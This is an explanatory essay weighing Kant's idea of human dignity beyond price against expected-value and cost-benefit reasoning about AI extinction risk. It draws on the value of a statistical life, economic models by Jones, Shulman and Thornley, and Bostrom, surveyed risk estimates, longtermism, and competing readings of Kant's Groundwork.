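# Human dignity beyond price and the weighing of AI catastrophe in numbers

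## Dignity, price and two example decisions

Human dignity is the worth or standing that someone has simply as a person. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that nothing else can match or replace this worth. The Catholic Church's *Declaration “Dignitas Infinita” on Human Dignity* (2024), published by the Vatican's doctrinal office, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, opens with the claim that every human person possesses "an infinite dignity".

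Economists and regulators usually assess danger to human life by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value, adding up the products and comparing the totals. Many people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use the same method, and because some of them think AI could kill everyone, their totals include billions of deaths.

These two ways of thinking can lead to conflicting advice about AI risk. Defenders of dignity hold that a person's worth cannot enter a calculation, and that giving it any number, however large, misunderstands what a person is. Those who rank risks reply that nobody can choose well about AI without calculating, because money spent on one danger cannot be spent on another, and a funder who refuses to calculate still makes a choice.

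The conflict is an old one in economics. In *Kantian Ethics and Economics*, the economist Mark D. White recalls a prominent colleague telling him that he could be an economist or a Kantian but not both. White decided to be both. He thinks the analysis of trade-offs is economics' most important contribution, and he also accepts Kant's view that each person has "an incalculable and incomparable worth".

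### Price and dignity

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant writes that everything of value has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and a dignity if nothing can. A bridge has a price because, if it collapses, a new bridge or the money to build one can replace it, but no other person can replace a man who dies in the collapse.

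In Kant's sense, anything replaceable therefore has a price, even if nobody sells it. Dignity is not a very high price, because something with a very high price can still be replaced, only at greater expense.

The Dicastery uses the related term "ontological dignity" for the dignity that people have because they exist and because God wills, creates and loves them. They cannot lose it, even by doing great evil.

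### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In symbols, for an act A with possible outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on:

EV(A) = Pr(O₁ | A) × v(O₁) + Pr(O₂ | A) × v(O₂) + …

Here Pr(O₁ | A) is the probability of the first outcome if someone does A, and v(O₁) is the value of that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $100, a 30% chance of winning $300 and a 20% chance of winning $200. Its expected value is $50 + $90 + $40 = $180. This is roughly the average payout over a great many tickets, though no single ticket pays $180.

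Decision theorists usually write "utility" where the formula above has "value", and they call the rule "maximize expected utility". One can read the rule as describing what suits a particular person, given that person's preferences. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith (2025) sets out a moral reading, in which the values stand for how good or bad outcomes really are, the probabilities stand for what the evidence supports, and only the acts with the highest total are morally permissible. The dispute about dignity concerns this moral reading.

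The standard theory gives every outcome a real number. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this means that no outcome has infinite value and that all outcomes are comparable. Both assumptions cause trouble here, because Kant and the Dicastery use the words "infinite" and "incomparable" for the worth of persons.

### The value of a statistical life

Adding deaths and dollars together requires a dollar value for a death, and governments already have one. The value of a statistical life is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a question-and-answer page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Across the group, that means one fewer expected death.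 Together they would pay 100,000 × $100 = $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life.

The EPA says the value of a statistical life is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. It has proposed calling it the "value of mortality risk reduction" because the old name sounds like a price on someone's life.

The estimates come mostly from behaviour. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who developed the modern method, told Clark Merrefield, in *Q&A*, that he began with the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs. He later looked at whether safer cars cost more and whether houses near hazardous waste sell for less. Other researchers survey people directly. Viscusi would now choose about $13 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million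 for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

The dollar value placed on a life can decide a policy. Until 1980, Viscusi said, agencies valued a death at a few hundred thousand dollars, essentially the victim's lost earnings. At that value, the costs of a proposed rule on hazardous chemicals at work exceeded its benefits. When he used his own figure of three to four million dollars, the benefits grew tenfold, and the White House approved the rule.

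### The grant case

From here on, "AI catastrophe" means an event in which advanced AI kills a large part or all of humanity. The two cases below assume that all 8 billion people die and leave out people not yet born. Both cases are hypothetical and use invented probabilities and benefits to keep the arithmetic simple.

In the grant case a foundation has money for one grant. A rescue grant would save 2,000 people almost surely. A safety grant of the same size would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 8 billion people from 5% to 4.9999%. Counted in expected lives, and treating "almost surely" as a probability of 1:

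- Rescue grant: 1 × 2,000 = 2,000 lives
- Safety grant: (0.05 − 0.049999) × 8,000,000,000 = 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 lives

The safety grant saves four times as many lives in expectation. If a million separate worlds each faced the same danger, about 50,000 would suffer the catastrophe without the grant, and about 49,999 with a grant in every world. The 8 billion people in the one spared world would survive, an average of 8,000 lives for each of the million grants. In any single world, the grant almost certainly makes no difference to whether anyone lives or dies.

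The starting figure of 5% does not affect the result. A cut from 60% to 59.9999% would also save 8,000 expected lives, because it is the same reduction of one in a million. The two grants would save the same number of expected lives if the safety grant cut the risk by 2,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or 1 in 4 million. A foundation that overestimates the effect of its safety grant by more than a factor of four has picked the wrong grant by its own standard. It is hard to see how anyone could measure an effect that small.

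### The release case

In the release case a company must decide whether to release an AI system that will bring $1 trillion in benefits and, with probability p, will kill 8 billion people. One side of the choice is in dollars and the other in deaths, so the calculation needs the exchange rate. At $10 million per statistical life:

- Expected benefit: $1,000,000,000,000
- Expected loss: p × 8,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 = p × $80,000,000,000,000,000
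- Break-even: p = $1 trillion ÷ $80,000 trillion = 1 in 80,000

The release passes the test if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 80,000 (0.00125%) and fails if it is higher. At the break-even point, the expected number of deaths is 8 billion ÷ 80,000 = 100,000, which at $10 million each equals the trillion-dollar gain. This calculation includes the gain whether or not the catastrophe happens. Counting it only if the catastrophe does not happen moves the break-even point to 1 in 80,001.

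A higher value of life makes the test stricter by proportionally lowering the break-even probability. That probability is 1 in 104,000 at Viscusi's $13 million and about 1 in 114,000 at the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. None of the official figures changes the order of magnitude.

Split equally, the trillion comes to $125 for each person on Earth, in return for a 1-in-80,000 chance of death. That is the same rate as in the EPA's example, where people pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance. But in that example a group of 100,000 people can expect about one death, while the release kills either nobody or everybody. We can't tell from wages for dangerous jobs whether the rate stays the same when all the deaths would happen together.

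Equal shares are also an assumption. The EPA acknowledges that a benefit-cost test does not consider how gains and losses are distributed among people. It justifies the test on the grounds that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, but after this catastrophe no one would be left to pay or receive compensation.

### Three comparisons

"Weighing" lives, a natural description of both cases, can refer to three different comparisons, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

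Some decisions weigh a person against a thing, as when a factory owner can save either a trapped worker or an $11 million machine. An owner who took $10 million as the worker's price would save the machine. Kant's distinction between price and dignity applies directly, since the machine can be replaced by an equivalent and the worker cannot. The EPA's account of its figure also rules out this use, because the figure does not measure the value of saving a particular person from certain death.

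The rule that no thing is equivalent to a person does not determine how to weigh persons against each other. If the grant case involved no risk, a rescuer might have to choose between saving one group of 2,000 people and a different group of 8,000. Everyone in both groups has dignity, and nothing with a price is at stake, so the rule gives no basis for choosing. The philosopher Samuel Kerstein's *Kantian Dignity and the Allocation of Scarce, Life-Saving Resources* examines cases of this kind, in which someone must distribute a life-saving resource among people who all need and want it. Kantians disagree about these cases. The Bahá'í Chair for World Peace's *Kant and Dignity in Modern Debates* reports the view that nobody can weigh or compare the value of human lives, as well as Kerstein's own view that human worth is preeminent but not incomparable.

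The remaining comparison sets a risk to persons against a certain good. Smith starts from a principle that many people find obvious, that one should never kill an innocent person to spare others a mild headache, however many others there are. This gives life lexical priority over headaches, meaning no amount of the lower good can outweigh any amount of the higher one. The principle is about certain outcomes, and Smith then asks what happens if sparing people the headaches brings only a 50% chance that an innocent person dies, or 20%, or 1%, or 0.000001%. A person can be quite sure of the answer when the death is certain and have no ready answer when its chance is 0.000001%.

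Each invented case combines two of these comparisons. The release case weighs a material gain against a risk to human lives. At p = 1 the company would be trading everyone's life for a trillion dollars, which almost nobody would defend, but at 1 in 80,000 it looks more like an ordinary decision about safety. The value of a statistical life makes the two easy to confuse, because it is derived from what people pay to avoid small risks but expressed as a sum of money per death. The grant case has people on both sides, and compares a near-certain rescue with a slight reduction in risk. Unlike the company, which would create the danger, the foundation faces a threat that exists whatever it does.

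There are three competing views on how to decide such cases. People who weigh AI catastrophe in numbers think it should be counted like any other loss, by its probability and its death toll. Kant held that a person has a dignity that has no equivalent and that nobody may weigh against a price. The Catholic Church's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith says this dignity is infinite and holds "in and beyond every circumstance" because it rests on the person's very being.

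## The case for weighing AI catastrophe in numbers

People who weigh catastrophes in numbers start from the premise that budgets are finite. Suppose a government has $100 million and must choose between two safety rules that each cost the full amount. One would prevent two deaths and the other fifty. A minister who finds it degrading to compare rules by their death tolls may pick the first, perhaps because its victims are easier to picture. The minister would not have explicitly put a value on anyone's life, but forty-eight more people would die than under the second rule. Writing down the comparison would also have let others check it and object to it.

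Counting also has a moral basis. In a death toll, a stranger counts as much as a neighbour or a head of state. John Stuart Mill credited Jeremy Bentham with the maxim that everybody should count for one and nobody for more than one, and those who count lives see counting as a way to respect persons when they cannot help everyone. They would add that people who refuse to count tend to favour victims with names and faces, which the victims of an AI catastrophe do not have until it happens.

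### Why a statistical life is not a person's price

People are more suspicious of putting a dollar value on a life than of counting lives, because the dollar value looks like the price on a person that Kant ruled out. Economists answer that nobody buys or sells a life. The figure, currently $14.2 million at the Department of Transportation, only adds up what many people pay to be slightly safer.

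The figure also reflects people's own judgement of how much safety is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that policies based on willingness to pay tend not to charge citizens much more than it is in their own interests to pay. A regulator who spent ten times as much per death avoided would take money that people would rather spend on housing or medicine, and some of that spending also keeps them alive.

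Valuing lives by willingness to pay has a weaker claim to equal treatment than simply counting them. Willingness to pay rises with income, so a method that followed it strictly would value a banker's safety above a cleaner's. The Department of Transportation avoids this by choosing to apply one national figure to everyone, and a worldwide figure would require a similar choice.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

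The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the value of a statistical life to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person. GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000, so Americans should be willing to pay more than a year's entire output to remove the risk. What they should actually spend depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones derives this condition for the best level of spending:

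s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the probability of extinction, and η is the percentage by which that probability falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, about 180 for an average American ($10 million divided by $56,000). With a deliberately low η of 0.01 and a 1% risk of extinction, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, which makes s a little under 1.8% of GDP.

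The full model lets η change as spending rises. Its baseline assumes a single 1% chance of extinction, ten years from now, if nobody spends anything. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. People not yet born count for nothing in this result. Jones then changes one input at a time:

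| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2 |
| Catastrophe 20 years away | 10.2 |
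| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5 |

The best level of spending falls if the money becomes either more or less effective. More effective spending gives society most of the available protection for less, while less effective spending no longer buys enough protection to be worth the cost.

The best level of spending is above 5% in every row, but it can drop to zero under other assumptions. Jones shows that, as an approximation, spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness multiplied by the willingness to pay is greater than 1. This product is 3 in the baseline. The best level of spending is zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, which lowers the product to 0.3, or if the money is five times less effective, which also lowers it below 1.

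To allow for uncertainty about all the inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes, which is the evidence the case for spending needs most. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not give an exact figure.

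Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they ask how much consumption a planner would give up every year, forever, to guarantee a safe and very prosperous AI future. Even with catastrophe probabilities of 0.01, which they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and place at the bottom of the expert range, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year. They call present underinvestment in AI safety "colossal".

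Both of these models describe an idealised society. Shulman and Thornley work with the procedure that US agencies already use, and they include nuclear war and engineered pandemics along with AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and their calculation goes as follows:

- A package of measures costs less than $400 billion over a decade and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
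- A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 lives saved in expectation.
- At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

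Shulman and Thornley chose the low value of life and the high discount rate to make the test hard to pass. With the department's main value of life for 2021, $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. The calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. They say that if other countries shared the bill, even a $1 trillion measure with the same effect could be worth funding.

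The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To support it, they imagine a very large set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That is a judgement, but it could be somewhat too high without changing the result, because on their strictest assumptions the package breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. A reduction of 0.01 points would be worth only about $65 billion, far less than the package costs.

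AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. On the same strict assumptions, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

### How much risk to accept

Besides how much to spend on safety, society must decide whether to build the technology at all. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models how long a society would choose to run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a constant annual chance of killing everyone. An extra year of growth is worth having as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is less than the growth rate divided by the annual risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six years of consumption at $40,000 a year.

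At an annual risk of 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Since 6 is less than 10, society should start the AI and stop it once people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption. At an annual risk of 2%, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start it.

How long society should run the AI in the first case depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and a year of life reaches a value of ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold. Society would then run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra income loses its value faster, so a year of life reaches a value of ten once consumption has grown by 57%. Society would stop after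 four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds. This table gives the highest probability of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite income | Infinite income, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
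| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite income does little to justify the gamble when γ is 2 or more, because wellbeing has a ceiling and a rich society is already near it. Longer lives justify much more risk. If successful AI also halves the ordinary death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. The gain is then in years of life, as the loss is, so the ceiling on the value of income doesn't limit it.

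The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases an argument on those extra years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he objects to comparing the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to Russian roulette. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation is also dangerous, just as about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence.

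He considers only people who are alive now and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If medicine developed by a superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Where x is the probability that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success brought only 60 years of life instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

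In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also calculates how long to delay launching an AI while researchers make it safer. For an AI that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched today, the best delay depends on how fast that risk falls. If it falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, and if it falls by 50% a year, 3.9 years. If it does not fall at all, the best choice is to launch immediately. But if each future year also counts 3% less than the one before, the best choice is never to launch, because the centuries that success could add then count for little. If success would also double the quality of life, launching immediately is best again.

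Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose. In many of his scenarios the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, a course he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that the analysis, which leaves out future generations, does not by itself imply any policy. Critics have still read it as an argument for haste. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationist position he finds in Bostrom's analysis abhorrent in present circumstances.

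Averaging raises a moral problem. In the simple model, launching an AI with a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to launching one certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% their 1,400 years. The average is 42 years in both cases, more than the 40 expected without the AI, so the model favors both launches, but most people would be appalled by the second. Jones averages in the same way. He acknowledges that his model treats the death of a tenth of the population and a one-in-ten chance of extinction as equally bad, although many people feel they differ.

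### What the estimates of catastrophe do to the sums

All of this requires a probability, and the published ones range from about 1% to near certainty. LeCun is at the low end. At the high end, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Between them are these estimates:

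- The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over the next century, from a 50% chance of human-level AI and a 20% chance that it ends in catastrophe.
- The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk at more than 10% before 2070.
- In a survey of machine learning researchers in 2022, the median answer was 5%.
- In a later survey of more than 2,500 researchers, which Jones cites, the median was 5% or 10% depending on the question, and the averages were above 10%.

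These figures measure somewhat different things. An existential catastrophe, as Ord uses the term, destroys humanity's long-term potential, and the 2022 survey asked about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Both include futures in which many people survive, so the figures may be too high for an AI catastrophe as this report defines it. They may also be too low, because an event that killed half of humanity would count as an AI catastrophe even if civilisation later recovered. The answers are also fragile, as Shulman and Thornley note that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording changed slightly. All four estimates date from 2024 or earlier, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

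The disagreement between LeCun and Ord matters less for spending decisions than it seems to. Jones's model justifies large sums at a risk of 1%. When he allowed the initial risk to be anywhere from 0% to 10%, average optimal spending rose from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs in which it was optimal to spend nothing fell to 12.8%. Someone who accepts his other assumptions should want to spend far more on safety whether LeCun or Ord is right.

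High estimates also carry more weight than low ones in an expected-value sum, so only someone confident that the risk is tiny can ignore them. A person who thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right should use their average, 5.05%, which is roughly half the high estimate and fifty times the low one.

Whether to build AI can depend on whose estimate of the risk is used. With γ at 2 and no gain in lifespan, Jones's highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. That is almost exactly the median estimate in the surveys, so on this model about half the researchers who answered should reject the gamble and half should accept it. If AI also halved the death rate, someone who shares Ord's 10% estimate should accept the gamble, but Yudkowsky and Soares should still refuse it.

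None of these estimates helps with the grant case, which turns only on how much a grant lowers the risk.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

The sums so far have mostly covered people alive today. Many people who work on existential risk think extinction would also be a loss because future generations would never live. This idea is part of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future should be a major moral priority.

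Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) argues that on many theories of value even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. In a passage quoted in Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Bostrom takes the loss from an existential catastrophe to be greater than the value of 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. He calls this figure conservative because it leaves out space colonisation and minds that run on computers. His example is a risk reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, which is worth 10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million, expected lives.

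The safety grant in the grant case lowers the risk by more than that, by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive, it saves 8,000 expected lives. With 10¹⁶ possible lives it saves:

0.000001 × 10,000,000,000,000,000 = 10,000,000,000 lives

That is 10 billion, more than the Earth's present population. The rescue grant, which almost certainly saves 2,000 people, would now rank below a safety grant that lowered the risk by only 1 in 5 trillion. No foundation could tell a grant with that effect from one with no effect, or from one that slightly raised the risk.

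The philosopher David Thorstad wrote his series to identify ways in which such estimates have been inflated. Whether or not he is right, the calculation now depends almost entirely on the size of the future population. A figure a thousand times smaller would still give 10 million expected lives, far more than any rescue could save. Many people also reject the premise that it would be a great moral loss if future people never existed, and it is a further question whether merely possible people have dignity.

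In Jones's models, giving future people more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. For a single gamble on infinite income, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as their weight increases, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because future people would live longer too.

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think governments should not base policy on the longtermist calculation. It would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now for tiny reductions in risk. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject this, and Shulman and Thornley see moral objections to imposing it on them. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they believe would reduce existential risk by almost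 as much. Governments could still fund refuges and similar projects when people now alive are willing to pay for them.

### Dignity in cost-benefit analysis

Executive Order 13563, which President Barack Obama signed in January 2011, directs US agencies to quantify costs and benefits as accurately as possible. It also lets them consider, and discuss in words, values that are difficult or impossible to quantify, including human dignity. Agencies were still citing the order in new rules in 2025, after the Trump administration had begun to change regulatory review.

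The legal scholar Rachel Bayefsky examined the practice in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2014. She opposed using willingness to pay to put a monetary value on dignity, and wanted agencies to describe specifically which dignitary interests a rule would affect. The public learns little about why a rule is worth the cost if an agency says only that the rule promotes dignity.

Agencies can also use break-even analysis. They add up the costs and benefits they can price, then ask how much the unpriced benefit would have to be worth for the rule to be justified. The Justice Department did this in 2010 for standards that gave wheelchair users more room in public toilets. For one type of toilet, the rule would break even if users valued their safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at about five cents a visit. The department could conclude that these benefits were worth more than that without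 putting an exact value on dignity.

The same method works for protection against catastrophe. On Shulman and Thornley's strictest assumptions, their package is justified if saving a life is worth at least $4.3 million. Someone who thinks a person is beyond price can accept that figure because it is only a minimum.

The release case is harder because the release puts lives at risk. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the company's trillion dollars would exceed the expected loss only if a life were worth less than $125 million. Anyone who approves the release on those grounds has to accept a maximum value for a human life, which a person who believes in dignity beyond price will refuse to do.

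## Kant's claim that a person has no equivalent

Any maximum value for a human life, whether $125 million or a thousand times that, is an equivalent in Kant's sense. Any larger sum would be worth more than the person. Kant argues against equivalents of this kind in the *Groundwork* (volume 4, pages 434 to 436 of the standard German edition).

### From market price to dignity

The passage describes what Kant calls the realm of ends, an ideal community of rational beings who make moral laws together and obey them. Everything in it has either a price or a dignity. Things that serve general human wants and needs have a market price. Things that meet no need but please someone's taste have a fancy price, which some translators call an "affective price."

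In Kant's examples, skill and hard work have a market price, wit and a lively imagination have a fancy price, and keeping promises and being kind on principle have an inner worth, or dignity.

US regulators once valued a death by the victim's lost earnings, which are a market price in Kant's sense, the price of their labour. The value of a statistical life is closer to a market price for safety. Kant's passage is compatible with putting a price on labour or safety, but it would be a mistake to treat either figure as the worth of the person who did the work or wanted the safety.

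Kant then explains why moral conduct has no price. The worth of keeping a promise lies in the principle the person acts on, and it remains even if the act achieves nothing. Something that only produced the same results would therefore not be a substitute. For this reason Kant places the moral way of thinking "infinitely far above all price", and he adds that nobody can measure it by a price or compare it with one without "mistaking and assailing its holiness".

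That famous sentence describes a way of thinking and does not mention persons. Kant connects it to them in two steps. Just before it, he writes that dignity belongs to "morality and humanity, insofar as it is capable of morality". The capacity is enough, so a habitual liar has dignity too. Just after it, he asks what entitles morality to such a high claim, and answers that a moral agent helps to make the law he obeys. At 4:436 he adds that this law determines the worth of everything else, so making it must have "an unconditioned, incomparable worth". Kant calls the capacity to give oneself the moral law autonomy and concludes that human dignity rests on it.

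### The Formula of Humanity

A few pages earlier, at 4:429, Kant states the rule that this worth supports, known as the Formula of Humanity. It requires us to use humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". The rule is one version of the categorical imperative, Kant's name for the moral law that binds people whatever they want.

The word "merely" matters, because people use one another all the time. A passenger uses a bus driver, who has agreed to drive. Kant's example of wrongful use is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he cannot. The lender could not possibly agree to being treated this way. Kant also thinks we must further other people's ends as far as we can, and not just leave them alone.

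It is not obvious how the formula applies to the release case. The borrower needs the lender's false belief to get the money, but the company does not need anyone to die to earn its trillion dollars. The deaths would be a side effect, so it is hard to say that the company uses the victims merely as a means. It is more useful to ask whether the people affected could agree. The company has not asked any of them, and although some would accept $125 for a 1-in-80,000 chance of death, others would refuse.

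How much more Kant's view rules out depends on what dignity is, and his interpreters disagree about that.

### Dignity as a supreme value

Many readers take dignity to be a value that persons possess, higher than the value of any thing. They have good textual grounds, since Kant writes of "absolute worth" at 4:428, equates dignity with "inner worth" at 4:435, and writes of "incomparable worth" at 4:436.

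Kant scholars disagree about what gives people a value that has no equivalent. Christine Korsgaard and Allen Wood point to the capacity to set ends, as Apaar Kumar explains in *Kant on the Ground of Human Dignity* (2021). Korsgaard argues that things become valuable because people choose them as ends, which makes humanity the source of value. Critics answer that people also choose trivial and wicked ends, while Kant ties dignity to morality. Henry Allison and others therefore point to the capacity to act morally. Richard Dean holds that only people who have a good will are ends in themselves, but this is hard to reconcile with Kant's demand that we respect even the vicious.

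On the value reading, the company may not calculate the break-even risk of 1 in 80,000, because the calculation prices each life at $10 million. It may still estimate the probability of catastrophe, and if persons have supreme value, it has strong reason to find out how likely an AI is to kill them. It may also count the 100,000 deaths expected at the break-even risk, since that figure involves no price.

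Using that figure to make a decision is harder. A company would plainly be trading persons for money if it knew its AI would kill everyone, but it may not be if its AI will almost certainly kill nobody. The answer depends partly on whether the value of a person is infinite, as Kenneth Walden (2023) argues in *Great Beyond All Comparison*.

The value reading also seems to permit some exchanges that many Kantians would reject. Suppose the benefit of the release were medicines that would save 200,000 people. Persons would then be on both sides of the comparison, and anyone trying to protect as much of this supreme value as possible could approve the release, because 200,000 is more than 100,000.

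### Dignity as a status

The philosopher Ralf Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, thinks this kind of exchange shows the flaw in the value reading. He argues that even an infinite or incomparable value would protect persons only against being exchanged for things, because one person's dignity could still be measured against another's. He cites Robert Nozick's remark that if Kant had thought of humanity as a value to protect, he would have told us to "minimize the use of humanity simply as a means". Kant instead forbade each of us to use people in that way.

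Bader's other arguments come from the structure of Kant's theory:

- Kant holds that a good will is the only thing good without condition. If humanity were also unconditionally good, it would have to be the same thing as a good will, but everyone has humanity and not everyone has a good will.
- For Kant, good things are states of affairs that we should bring about, such as someone's happiness. A person already exists before we act, and at 4:437 Kant calls such an end one that we must never act against.
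- In Kant's ethics the moral law comes first and determines what is morally good, so no value can serve as the law's foundation.
- Kant's duties include strict ones, such as not making false promises, and looser ones, such as helping others. The strict duties call for respect and the looser ones for promotion, and Bader argues that one value cannot call for both.

Bader concludes that dignity is a status. The categorical imperative requires people to act only on maxims, or personal principles of action, that could hold for everyone, and dignity determines who counts as "everyone". A carpenter may saw a plank in half without asking whether the plank could act on the same principle, but he has to ask this about his apprentice, who has the same status as he does. Persons are also useful, so on Bader's account they have a price as well as dignity, while things have only a price.

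Oliver Sensen gives dignity a smaller role. He argues that we must respect human beings because the moral law demands it, and that they have dignity for that reason. Bader quotes him as writing that dignity "is not itself a concept that carries any justificatory weight". Sensen can cite the sentence at 4:435 that makes morality the condition for being an end in oneself. Kumar replies that a condition may be necessary without being sufficient, and that Kant names autonomy, a feature of human beings, as the ground of dignity. Kumar thinks the moral law and the human capacity to adopt it ground dignity together. The texts seem to allow this view, but I don't think they settle the matter.

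Applying the status reading to the release case means examining the company's maxim. Suppose the maxim is to release any AI whose expected benefits exceed its expected losses, with a life priced at $10 million. If 80,000 companies each acted on it at the break-even risk, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one AI would kill everyone would be about 63%. Nobody could sensibly want that as a universal practice, since it would probably destroy the benefits it was meant to secure. But with ten companies the chance would be about 1 in 8,000. The result depends on how many others could act on the maxim and how narrowly it is described. The test can expose a company that makes an exception of itself, but it does not give a maximum acceptable risk.

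A company applying this test has to estimate probabilities, because it cannot state its maxim honestly without knowing what the AI might do. Bader's account allows for this, since he says the reasoning that proposes maxims deals with cause and effect, where people and things can play the same part. Moral status comes in afterwards, when we ask whom the maxim has to be acceptable for.

The status reading also bears on the 10¹⁶ possible future lives that some longtermists count. Bader argues that persons are ends that exist before we act, and merely possible people do not exist. If he is right, extinction would wrong the 8 billion people it killed, but it would not violate the dignity of people who were never born. Someone might still think their absence is a great loss, but for a reason other than dignity.

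### A recent defence of dignity as a value

Sebastian Muders (2024), in *Human Dignity as a Value*, argues that the status view is incomplete. He starts from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's point that a status is more than a list of rights and duties, because something has to explain why they belong together. Waldron is wary of calling that explanation a value, but Muders thinks a value is the natural candidate. If someone asks why we may not torture a cat, we can say that the cat matters in itself, and he thinks we should say the same of persons.

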